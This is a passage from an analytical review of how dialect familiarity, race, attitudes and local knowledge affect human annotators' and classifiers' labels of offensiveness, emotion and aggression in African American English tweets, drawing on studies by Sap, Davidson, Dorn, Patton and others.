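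Bergman and Diab didn't measure leniency by c. They used the "implied threshold" that Bakalar and colleagues had developed, which is the probability that a post on the annotator's borderline really is hateful. If it is 25%, the annotator deletes posts that have at least a one-in-four chance of being hateful. A higher implied threshold therefore means more leniency. If p is the share of posts that are truly hateful, the formula can be written as:

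implied threshold = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−c × d′))

The implied threshold depends on p as well as on the annotator. With H = 0.85 and F = 0.10, it is 13% if a tenth of the posts are hateful and 25% if a fifth are, so the same annotator would seem almost twice as lenient in the second case.

Bakalar and colleagues include p because, if an error is equally serious whichever group it affects, annotators should delete posts from every group at the same probability of hatefulness. An ambiguous post is more likely to be hateful where hate is common. The measure is therefore useful for checking whether a moderation system balances its errors fairly, but less useful for learning how annotators think, because some of the apparent leniency towards Moroccans could come from a higher share of hateful posts in the Moroccan sample. Bergman and Diab do not report those shares or each country's d′ and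 c.

### Better understanding or the benefit of the doubt

Bergman and Diab offer two explanations for their results. Annotators who know a variety and its context may be better at recognising what makes a post harmless, such as sarcasm or an idiom. Or they may give members of their own group the benefit of the doubt and withhold it from others.

Bergman and Diab recommend sending posts to people who know the variety, despite the annotators' leniency towards their own, because the annotators were also most accurate on Moroccan posts and because the varieties of Arabic differ so much. They accept that outsiders' errors could come from either misunderstanding or strictness.

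Either better understanding or leniency could have produced the high accuracy. If 10% of posts are offensive, the annotator in the earlier example would label 89.5% of their own group's posts correctly. If they judged another group more strictly but with the same ability, they would label only 82.7% of that group's posts correctly, because most posts are harmless and the extra strictness mainly adds false positives. The experts may also share the annotators' attitudes. If Moroccan annotators and experts on Morocco both give Moroccans the benefit of the doubt, their labels will agree more often for that reason alone.

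Hit rates and false positive rates for each country would show whether d′, c or both had changed. Even then, a change in c could come from a harsher impression of the posts. Because all the annotators lived in Morocco, the study also can't show whether Iraqis, for instance, would be equally lenient with Iraqi posts. Moroccan posts may have been easier to judge.

The experts' own labels point in that direction. They agreed with each other on 92% of Moroccan items but on only 64% of Egyptian ones. If two Egyptian experts agree 64% of the time, a third who was just as good would probably match either of them about as often, so an outsider could hardly be expected to reach 87%. (Several experts adjudicated content to check its quality, so the final labels may be more reliable than these figures suggest.)

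Inconsistent expert labels are a less convincing explanation for the difference in leniency. Suppose again that 10% of posts are hateful, and that the experts mislabel one post in ten at random. Half of the posts they label hateful would then be harmless. An annotator who actually catches 85% of hateful posts (H = 0.85) and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones (F = 0.10) would appear to catch only about 48% and wrongly flag 11%, and so would look more lenient than they are. If hateful posts were rare and the experts' errors random, the Moroccan annotators should have looked especially lenient with Egyptians, but they looked stricter with Egyptians than with Moroccans.

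Some of the experts' disagreement may also reflect real differences of opinion. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, criticises comparisons between in-group and out-group annotators for assuming that everyone in a community experiences hate the same way.

### When the annotator's own group is the target

Bergman and Diab sorted posts by where their writers came from. Studies that sort posts by whom they attack often find that annotators from the attacked group are stricter than outsiders. *STAR* (2024) tested language models for harmful output and had annotators judge whether dialogues broke rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes. Annotators from the group concerned reported a violation in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 30%. When the researchers analysed each rule separately, the difference was statistically significant only for hate speech (50% against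 41%).

Those percentages alone don't show who was right. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues used an item response model, which estimates how hateful each comment is while allowing for differences between annotators. After controlling for estimated hatefulness, they found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments targeting their own racial group. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found the same tendency across a wider range of groups, though it was mild and not universal.

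Outsiders' leniency about attacks also varies with the group being attacked. According to *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), novice annotators assigned more hate speech labels to posts mentioning groups they considered competent and were less sensitive to hate against groups they stereotyped as incompetent.

An in-group annotator may therefore be lenient towards a writer from their community and strict about attacks on that community. When an AAE speaker teases a friend with a reclaimed slur, the writer and the apparent target belong to the same group, so leniency may make the annotator less likely to label the text offensive, while strictness may make them more likely to.

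### Experiments that estimate both

Signal detection theory is still uncommon in research on how people recognise prejudice. In *A missed opportunity* (March 2026), Merritt knew of no study that had used it to analyse whether people interpret ambiguous situations as prejudiced. Merritt argues that the usual methods confuse accuracy with a general tendency to call things prejudiced.

Jakob and colleagues have since estimated both quantities, though for pay decisions instead of text labels. Participants learned a rule that used three performance scores to decide whether an employee deserved a raise. They then saw employees' names, portraits and scores along with a panel's decisions, and flagged any decisions they suspected were biased. Because the rule determined who deserved a raise, the researchers knew which decisions were suspicious and could calculate hits and false positives.

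Participants' expectations about who usually suffers or benefits from discrimination affected their strictness. They perceived more discrimination when a decision fitted the familiar pattern, such as a woman being denied a raise. Whether a decision harmed the employee had a small effect on their ability and a large effect on their strictness. So people can judge similar evidence differently depending on whom it concerns, even when there is no language to misunderstand. Results from pay decisions can't show how much this contributes to errors on unfamiliar dialects.

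A comparable experiment on dialects would have fluent speakers and outsiders label the same posts, with enough offensive and harmless ones to estimate both rates for each group. It could also ask the two questions used in *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), in which 16,221 people rated how toxic online comments were and separately said whether the comments should stay up. They found at least slight toxicity in 48% of their ratings but wanted the comment removed in only 15%, so perceiving toxicity and wanting a comment removed are clearly different judgements. Outsiders would be forming a harsher impression of a dialect's harmless posts if they rated them as more toxic than fluent speakers did, and applying a lower threshold if they gave the same toxicity ratings but wanted more of the posts removed.

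## Offensiveness and emotion labels on African American English

The best-known evidence that annotators mislabel AAE comes from Sap and colleagues. They found that annotators labelled AAE tweets "offensive" and "abusive" unusually often, and that classifiers trained on those labels also flagged AAE more often. Stronger evidence of labelling error comes from their experiment, in which annotators became more lenient when a notice named the dialect or the writer's likely race.

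### Correlations in two Twitter datasets

Sap and colleagues worked mainly with two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. Thomas Davidson and others published the smaller one in 2017. They searched Twitter for about 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary, and collected at least three labels per tweet. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published the larger one in 2018. They combined a random sample of tweets with a set chosen for negative sentiment and offensive words, and had five workers label each tweet.

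Neither dataset records the writer's dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with an existing detector. It had learned from 60 million tweets with known locations, together with US census data, which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It gives each tweet a probability of being in AAE and another of being in "White-aligned" English. The table shows how the AAE probability correlated with each label:

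| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| Founta | None of these | 53,851 | −0.307 |

A correlation of 0.42 is moderate, with estimated dialect accounting for about 18% of the variation in the "offensive" label (0.42 squared). Annotators seem to have mostly taken what they were reacting to in AAE tweets for rudeness rather than hatred, since the correlation is much weaker for the most severe labels and slightly negative for them in the Davidson data.

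### Classifiers trained on the labels

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back:

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Davidson: false positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Founta: false positive rate for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

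In the Davidson data, the classifier was more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English, yet it wrongly predicted "offensive" for 46.3% of the AAE tweets that did not have this label. This was possible because very few AAE tweets lacked the label. The classifier's errors of all kinds made up only 5.7% of the AAE tweets, so the tweets without the label can have been at most 12.3% of the total (5.7 divided by 46.3). Annotators must therefore have labelled at least 87% of the AAE tweets "offensive", and a program that gave every AAE tweet this label would have been at least 87% accurate. A developer who checked only the accuracy for each dialect would have concluded that the classifier favoured AAE speakers.

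The classifiers also made the opposite mistake more often for White-aligned English. The one trained on the Founta data predicted "none" for 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but for only 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

These rates don't measure the annotators' own errors, because they treat the annotators' labels as correct.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets that had not been selected for offensive content. The classifier trained on the Davidson data gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's averages for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. They repeated the test on tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race, so they didn't need the dialect detector. With the Davidson classifier, the gap narrowed to 20.0%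 for African American authors against 13.5% for white authors. A smaller gap would be expected, since many African Americans don't tweet in AAE, or do so only sometimes.

Other datasets show the same pattern. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simpler classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All five classifiers gave at least one negative label more often to users whose tweets were mostly in AAE. Even the classifier trained on a dataset labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists predicted sexism almost twice as often for AAE users (2.3% against 1.2%). Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open toxicity model scores AAE text as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average.

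### Why the correlations do not prove error

AAE tweets could have a high share of "offensive" labels because annotators mislabel inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive more often than other inoffensive tweets, or because a larger share of the AAE tweets in the dataset is offensive than of the other tweets.

Sap and colleagues assumed in a footnote that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, adding that checking this would require a deep understanding of cultural norms. The assumption is reasonable for AAE in general, but much less safe for a dataset built by searching for offensive words, because such a search can collect different kinds of tweet from different groups. HateBase, for example, contains "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", which are usually harmless. If a search for "yankees" mostly finds baseball fans writing White-aligned English, and a search for swear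 words finds proportionally more AAE, then dialect and offensiveness will correlate even if every label is right.

The samples do seem lopsided. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that AAE is over-represented in the 2017 dataset, which two of them helped to create, because some AAE-associated search terms are far more common on Twitter than other terms on the list. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) pools 134,457 labelled tweets and finds that 94% of those the detector classes as AAE are labelled toxic, compared with 36% of those in standard English. Even a strict outsider is very unlikely to find 94% of ordinary AAE conversation toxic.

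Another result in the appendix to the study by Sap and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They scored tweets with Perspective, a toxicity detector from Alphabet. Its scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta data, but at 0.056 in 100,000 random tweets. Some of the drop is probably a statistical effect of toxic tweets being rarer in a random sample, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much the keyword searches contributed.

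The dialect detector may add to the problem because it infers dialect from a tweet's words. If a swear word raises the detector's estimate that a tweet is in AAE and also makes annotators more likely to label it offensive, the estimates and labels will correlate whatever dialect the writer speaks. Sap and colleagues tested this by removing all the tweets that contained a given word, one word at a time, and recalculating the correlations. Nearly all the correlations held; the exception was the one for "hateful" in the Founta data, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without the tweets that contained the n-word in its "-a" spelling. But removing one word at a time can't rule out that several swear words together produce the correlations.

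The labels may still be wrong, and the Founta labels are especially suspect because 48% of the workers were in Venezuela. Davidson and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators did not consider whether these workers knew English well enough for the task, let alone AAE.

### The same tweets with a notice about the writer

Sap and colleagues avoided the sampling problem in their experiment by having separate groups of annotators label the same tweets. They chose 1,351 tweets with a mix of dialects and labels from the two datasets and recruited three groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. The control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 workers also saw the dialect an AI system had detected, and 81 others saw the tweet with the writer's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each group supplied five annotations per tweet, in which workers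 said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

| Answers about AAE tweets | No notice | Dialect notice | Race notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone: "yes" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: "maybe" | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offends me: "yes" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offends me: "maybe" | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

Both notices significantly reduced the workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the race notice significantly reduced their ratings of whether it offended them personally. Since all the groups read the same tweets, neither the keyword searches nor a difference in true toxicity can explain these results. Some of the labels must have depended on what the workers knew or assumed about the writer.

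The reason the workers changed their answers is less clear. Sap and colleagues mention that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may hold back a negative judgement. About three quarters of their workers were white, and a worker who sees the words "likely Black/African American" above a tweet can guess what the study is about.

The workers may also have been following instructions. The notices explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and listed the n-word in its "-a" spelling and the suffix "-ass" as harmless in AAE. In the race condition, the worked examples included two tweets by Black writers that contained these words, both marked as not toxic. The researchers also warned in the instructions that they might limit the work of anyone whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for", so workers who wanted to keep earning had a reason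 to apply the rule whether or not they believed it.

With the dialect notice, the instructions probably influenced workers more than embarrassment did. The workers mainly revised their estimate of whether *others* would take offence, as expected of people who had just learned that AAE speakers consider a word harmless. Someone anxious about seeming prejudiced would presumably first change the answer about their own feelings. The race notice lowered both answers, so embarrassment could have played a larger part there.

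Even if the workers learned something, the experiment doesn't show that their labels became more accurate, because it had no reference labels from AAE speakers. The workers may have become better at telling harmless AAE tweets from offensive ones (a higher d′ in signal detection theory) or more lenient with all AAE tweets, including real insults (a higher c). Sap and colleagues also report the effect only for AAE tweets, so readers can't check whether the notices made workers more lenient in general.

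The results are probably a little less certain than the very small p-values suggest. The 81 workers in the race condition supplied 6,755 annotations, about 83 each, and a simple t-test treats these as independent even though annotations from the same worker partly reflect that worker's habits.

### Swear words as a misleading cue

The annotation instructions mentioned "-ass" because AAE speakers use it in ways that outsiders easily misread. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

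Profanity predicts a toxic label much better than dialect does. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) sorted potentially toxic words in the Founta data into three groups and measured how strongly each correlated with a toxic label, meaning "abusive" or "hateful". The correlation was 0.67 for swear words, 0.26 for slurs and outdated names for minorities, and 0.04 for neutral mentions of a minority, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

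The annotators rarely labelled tweets containing slurs as harmless. Of the tweets that Zhou and colleagues set aside for testing, 553 contained a slur or an outdated name. The error rates they report for their classifier imply that annotators had labelled at most 14 of these as harmless, and the classifier wrongly flagged 86% of those. It also flagged 65% of the harmless tweets with swear words.

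In AAE tweets, the "abusive" label seems more closely associated with casual cursing than with personal attacks. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted 75,023 of the Founta tweets into 30 topics by vocabulary and found only two that were strongly linked to abuse. One consisted of everyday cursing and was much more common in AAE. A typical example begins "i hate ole dusty *ss mississippi", but its writer goes on to say that some moments make it worth being there. Davidson and Bhattacharya doubt that such tweets were meant to be abusive. The other topic mixed personal attacks, angry outbursts and pornography, and among abusive tweets it was less common in those written in AAE.

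Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets containing the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which appeared in 2.25% of the tweets by AAE users and 0.15% of those by users of White-aligned English. In both groups, the classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled more than 99% of these tweets "hate speech" or "offensive", and the Founta classifier labelled more than 99% "hateful" or "abusive". Most of the dialect gap therefore disappears among tweets that contain the word. The classifiers flag AAE users more often overall partly because those users write the word fifteen times as often.

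Even among tweets containing the word "bitch", the Founta classifier predicted hate speech for 7.4% of those by AAE users and 2.7% of those by other users. Something besides that word must have affected the predictions, possibly other swear words in the same tweets.

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested how much profanity matters. They trained new classifiers on the same two datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE, then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of them with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share of these tweets that the Davidson classifier labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. With the Founta classifier, the share labelled "hateful" fell from 28% to 5%, and the share labelled "abusive" fell from 68% to 51%.

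The classifier still flagged 64% of the reworded tweets as offensive, compared with 28% of AAE tweets in general. Faulty rewording explains part of this difference, since only 78% of a sample of 50 had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. If the classifier continued to flag 96% of the unsuccessful rewordings, it would still have flagged about 55% of the successful ones. People who swear in a tweet may also be angrier or ruder in the rest of it, so some of those predictions may be right.

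Grammar seemed to make almost no difference. Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for words and phrases typical of four areas of AAE grammar:

| Tweets containing | Number | Called offensive (Davidson) | Called abusive (Founta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliaries, such as "finna" or "we was" | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Aspect markers, such as "he be" | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| Preverbal markers, such as "ain't" | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
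| Sentence patterns, such as "can't nobody" | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |
| All AAE tweets | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |

But every tweet in this table is in AAE. The comparison shows that AAE tweets with these phrases fare about as well as AAE tweets in general, many of which have unconventional grammar or spelling that a short list of phrases would miss. It doesn't show how the same sentences would have fared in standard English, which Harris and colleagues recommend testing in future work.

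Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, give examples that contain no profanity. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 for toxicity and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, and another popular detector scored them at 0.03 and 0.76. Across four datasets of tweets, video captions and interviews, texts with more AAE expressions tended to get higher toxicity scores, even after statistical controls for grammar and other vocabulary. Grammar also matters in other tasks. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that double negatives such as "ain't nobody" are among the strongest triggers for language models to switch to standard English when continuing an AAE text.

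Profanity is therefore the largest known cue, but not the only one. But all of these results come from classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence of the annotators' habits. A classifier that mislabels text containing "fuhgit" may do so only because the word was missing from its training data.

### Emotion labels from fluent speakers and outsiders

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach, comparing outsiders' emotion labels with those of AAE speakers. The study used 875 tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. About half scored high on dialect density, which measures how many features of AAE a text contains. Twelve annotators rated each of seven emotions in the tweets as absent, slightly present or strongly present. Three were African Americans fluent in AAE (the in-group), and the other nine did not speak it.

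Agreement between pairs of annotators was low overall, with an average kappa of 0.32, but it varied a great deal by emotion. The in-group annotators, three fluent speakers, reached 0.71 on anger but only 0.48 on disgust. The outsiders' highest kappa was 0.50, for anger and joy. The in-group annotators seem to have interpreted the tweets more similarly than the outsiders did, at least on anger.

In-group annotators, who were fluent in AAE, reported more of nearly every emotion than outsiders did, regardless of dialect density. The exception was disgust, which outsiders reported more often in AAE-dense tweets. Outsiders reported less anger in AAE than in-group annotators did, contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

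The outsiders relied more on profanity than the in-group annotators did. Dorn and colleagues used regressions to estimate how strongly each dialect feature was related to each annotator's labels. The average effect size for the n-word was 0.29 among outsiders and 0.17 among in-group annotators, and for "-ass" it was 0.21 and 0.17. The in-group's labels were most strongly related to the "done" in "she done left already", a grammatical marker that emphasises that an action is complete. These averages include only statistically significant effects, which tends to exaggerate them. The dialect features together explained only about a quarter of the variation in outsiders' anger labels.

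Dorn and colleagues found that emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger more often in tweets dense with African American English (AAE). They treated in-group annotators' labels as correct for these tweets and used all annotators' labels for the rest. By this standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on tweets with little or no AAE and 60% on AAE-dense ones. The rate also more than doubled for the three other models that performed well enough to compare. One of them, GPT-4o mini, missed joy four times as often in AAE-dense tweets.

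The in-group had only three annotators, and most of these results rest on even fewer. Two of them labelled 76% of the AAE-dense tweets, and only one labelled the remaining 24%. If one of the three used the "disgust" label sparingly, that alone could explain the difference from the outsiders. Four of the twelve annotators also co-wrote the paper, so they knew what it was about.

The different reference labels probably don't explain the rise in false positives for anger, though. The in-group reported more anger, so using their labels for the AAE-dense tweets should have left fewer tweets that a model could wrongly label as angry. The study also counted an emotion as present when annotators sharply disagreed, which should have reduced that number further. A bigger difficulty is that the density score counts the n-word and "-ass" as features of AAE. The AAE-dense tweets therefore contain more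 of these terms by design, and a model that mistakes swearing for anger would do worse on them even if it handled the rest of the dialect correctly. Separating the effect of swearing from that of the rest of the dialect would require comparing AAE tweets with equally profane tweets in standard English.

The 60% also depends on a low cut-off, since Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as predicted if its score was at least 0.05. A higher cut-off would lower both of SpanEmo's rates and might change the ratio between them.

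### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group have adopted for their own use, often as a sign of affection or solidarity. Unlike most swear words, it can be friendly or hateful depending on who says it, which makes it particularly hard to label from the text alone.

Spelling gives some guidance on whether the n-word is offensive. Davidson and colleagues explain that the "-er" form is generally a racist insult, while African Americans typically use the "-a" form innocuously. But white people use the "-a" form too. Critics of the 2017 dataset argued that annotators should never have been able to label this form offensive, because it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues accept that nobody should penalise African Americans for using it, but they ask what a moderator should do when a white user directs it at a Black user. A rule that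 always treats the "-a" form as harmless would allow that post.

Classifiers that handle ordinary swearing well can still misjudge reclaimed slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors. Four models that its creators tested in 2021 classified harmless profanity almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs right. The test includes sentences as plain as "We fought hard for queer rights". HateCheck tests whether models can identify hateful sentences, and "offensive" is a much lower bar than "hateful", so the good results for profanity need not conflict with the findings on swear words in AAE.

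The obvious solution is to ask members of the community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* describes a study that did this for three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an insult for gay men) and the b-word ("bitch"). The researchers recruited annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers and gave them 100 texts for each word. Six people completed the task for the n-word. The annotators said whether each use of the word was reclaimed or derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

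The table shows the agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa:

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the word reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is not? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

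All of these values are very low. Alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. If 95% of all answers were "yes", chance alone would produce about 90% agreement, so an observed agreement of 90% would give an alpha of about 0. This might explain the −0.06, if the annotators wanted nearly every post by an outsider reported. It can't explain the low values for the answers about reclamation, where all the annotators agreed on just 3% to 7% of the texts.

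The paper treats the disagreement as a real difference in how people feel about the words. Its interviews support this, since interviewees described how their upbringing and communities had changed what they were comfortable with. But unfamiliarity with AAE may also explain some of the disagreement. The researchers selected annotators by identity, not by whether they spoke AAE. Some had learned English as a second language, and one of the two people interviewed about the n-word grew up in Nigeria. A Black annotator from another country may misread an AAE tweet for the same reasons as any other outsider. Missing context also caused problems. For example, one tweet paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, which only readers who knew the song would recognise.

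The annotators' answers changed with the author they were asked to imagine. For tweets with the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective in effect scores the word as if the author weren't Black.

Annotators who see only the text have to imagine an author too. One who pictures a white stranger using the n-word may be right to call the post hateful under that assumption, and wrong about the actual post. Some of the leniency that followed the race notice in the experiment by Sap and colleagues may have been a correction of this kind. (It would not work equally well on everyone. Sabadin and colleagues cite later research by Sap and others in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.)

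However, knowing who wrote a post is not always enough to determine the correct label. Suppose a Black user posts a joke containing the n-word, and four of six Black annotators would leave it up while two would report it. An outsider who reports it makes an error by the majority's standard but agrees with two of the six.

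## Which features of an annotator predict errors

A dataset's creators can't assume that recruiting annotators by race will produce correct labels for African American English if six Black annotators can disagree about a joke containing the n-word. They could also look for people who speak the dialect, who know the place the texts come from, or who hold certain attitudes. These criteria overlap but don't select exactly the same people. Race is among the easiest to check because some crowdsourcing platforms already record it, but it may not be the best predictor of errors.

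### Race and racist beliefs

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked crowd workers in the United States to rate posts and then answer questions about themselves. In the first of two studies, 641 workers (85% white and 13% Black) rated the same 15 posts. Five were in AAE without swearing, five contained swearing but no AAE, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. In the second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE, some of which contained swear words or slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rated each post.

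The workers rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into one offensiveness score. They measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, in which people say, for example, whether they agree that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem. Other scales measured traditionalism (valuing obedience, self-restraint and custom), linguistic purism (believing in "good proper English"), empathy, altruism, support for the freedom to say offensive things, and belief that hate speech does harm. The second study used only one question for each attitude.

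The table shows which annotator features were associated with higher ratings of AAE posts. The figures are correlations for the first study and regression coefficients for the second, so they are not directly comparable between studies. A dash means the researchers found no significant association, and an asterisk marks a borderline one.

| Feature of the annotator | First study: offensive | First study: racist | Second study: offensive | Second study: racist |
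|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | – | 0.089 | 0.133* | – |
| Conservative politics | – | 0.076* | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| Traditionalism | – | – | 0.137 | 0.110* |
| Support for offensive speech | – | – | – | 0.217 |
| Linguistic purism | – | – | – | – |
| Race (Black or white) | – | – | – | – |

Workers with more racist beliefs tended to rate AAE as more toxic, but the effect was small and appeared for a different question in each study. A correlation of 0.089 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Racist beliefs predicted much more strongly whether a worker would overlook racism. For posts that were prejudiced against Black people, the correlation between racist beliefs and "racist" ratings was −0.574, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

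The first study may understate the effect on AAE. Few workers scored high on racist beliefs, which makes any correlation with them harder to detect. Its five AAE posts also contained no swearing, the largest known cue for mistaking AAE for abuse. The second study included AAE posts with swearing, and conservatives rated those containing the "-a" spelling of the n-word as considerably more racist than other workers did (a coefficient of 0.465).

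The workers' race made no significant difference to their ratings of AAE in either study. In the first study, Black and white workers' average offensiveness ratings differed by 0.14 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen worker from the group with the higher average would give a higher rating than one from the other group only about 54% of the time.

This doesn't rule out a modest effect. Only about 83 of the workers were Black, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Racist beliefs did not significantly predict the offensiveness ratings in that study either. Because the evidence for attitudes is weak and the evidence about race is imprecise, we can't conclude that attitudes matter for AAE and race doesn't.

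Two groups can also give the same average rating and still disagree about individual posts. Scores from the toxicity detector Perspective for AAE posts correlated slightly better with white workers' "racist" ratings than with Black workers' (a difference of 0.08, which is a borderline result). If that difference is real, the two groups were about equally strict overall but objected to somewhat different posts.

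### Why race is a poor substitute for fluency

Sap and colleagues did not ask whether the workers spoke AAE, and some of the Black workers probably didn't. Similarly, many of the Black court reporters in Philadelphia said they did not speak AAE themselves, and the Black reporters as a group transcribed it no more accurately than their white colleagues.

Suppose, for illustration, that fluent AAE speakers wrongly flag 10% of harmless AAE posts and everyone else wrongly flags 30%. If 60% of the Black annotators on a platform are fluent, their average error rate is 18%, so recruiting by race would remove many of the errors. If only 10% are fluent, their average is 28%. A study with a few dozen Black annotators would then probably find no effect of race, even though the error rate is two thirds lower among fluent speakers.

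The three in-group annotators in the emotion study by Dorn and colleagues were both African American and fluent in AAE, so we can't tell from their labels whether race or fluency mattered. Researchers would need to include Black annotators who don't speak AAE and fluent speakers who aren't Black to separate the two.

### What local knowledge adds

Even a fluent speaker may not know the people, places and events that a post refers to. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared local experts' and outsiders' labels for 1,851 tweets with images. The tweets came from 173 users connected, directly or through others, to Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member in Chicago who was killed in 2014. The researchers wanted to train a system to detect aggression and grief, so that community organisations could intervene before violence broke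 out.

The two experts were African Americans whom a Chicago violence prevention organisation had recommended. One was a man from the community in his early twenties and the other an outreach worker in her late twenties. The outsiders were two social work students, one African American and one white. They learned about the local gangs, spent a week reading the accounts of twenty users and practised on 100 posts. All four annotators then labelled every tweet for aggression, loss and substance use:

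| Share of tweets labelled | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Second expert | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| First student | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Second student | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |

The students saw far less aggression than the experts did. In 19% of the tweets, at least one member of one group saw aggression and neither member of the other group did. The experts were the group that saw it in about 95% of those cases. Outsiders can therefore see less aggression in a community's posts than insiders do, whereas they usually label AAE "offensive" more often than insiders do.

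Many of the disagreements involved hand gestures. The experts explained that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance to the gang, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. The two groups disagreed about aggression in 42% of the 572 tweets with a hand gesture in the image. The gestures did not make the students significantly more likely to choose "aggression". Patton and colleagues point out that adding more annotators like the students would probably not have revealed the problem.

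The experts used knowledge other than dialect to interpret images. One expert recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and labelled the tweet as loss. Both experts recognised a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed.

Interpreting text can depend on local knowledge in the same way. In earlier work on the same project, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, hired two formerly gang-involved young men, one Black and one Latino, to interpret tweets. They recognised that one tweet, which denied killing somebody's friend and looked like a reference to a real murder, was a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. In another tweet, the writer claimed to be smoking "Jay". Jay was a rival whom the writer had allegedly killed, and using his name for marijuana insulted his gang. An outsider might have labelled the tweet as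 drug use.

An outsider would probably have labelled the lyric as aggression and missed the aggression in the insult. An AAE speaker from Atlanta could make the same two mistakes even if they understood every word.

Frey and colleagues report that the young men they consulted as local experts at first left out vital information because they thought it was common knowledge. The men began to notice these omissions only after labelling tweets alongside people who didn't know the area. Their interpretations sometimes conflicted because their experiences differed. Local knowledge also goes out of date quickly because conflicts between gangs keep changing, so the researchers had to keep consulting the men.

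### Knowledge or a different standard

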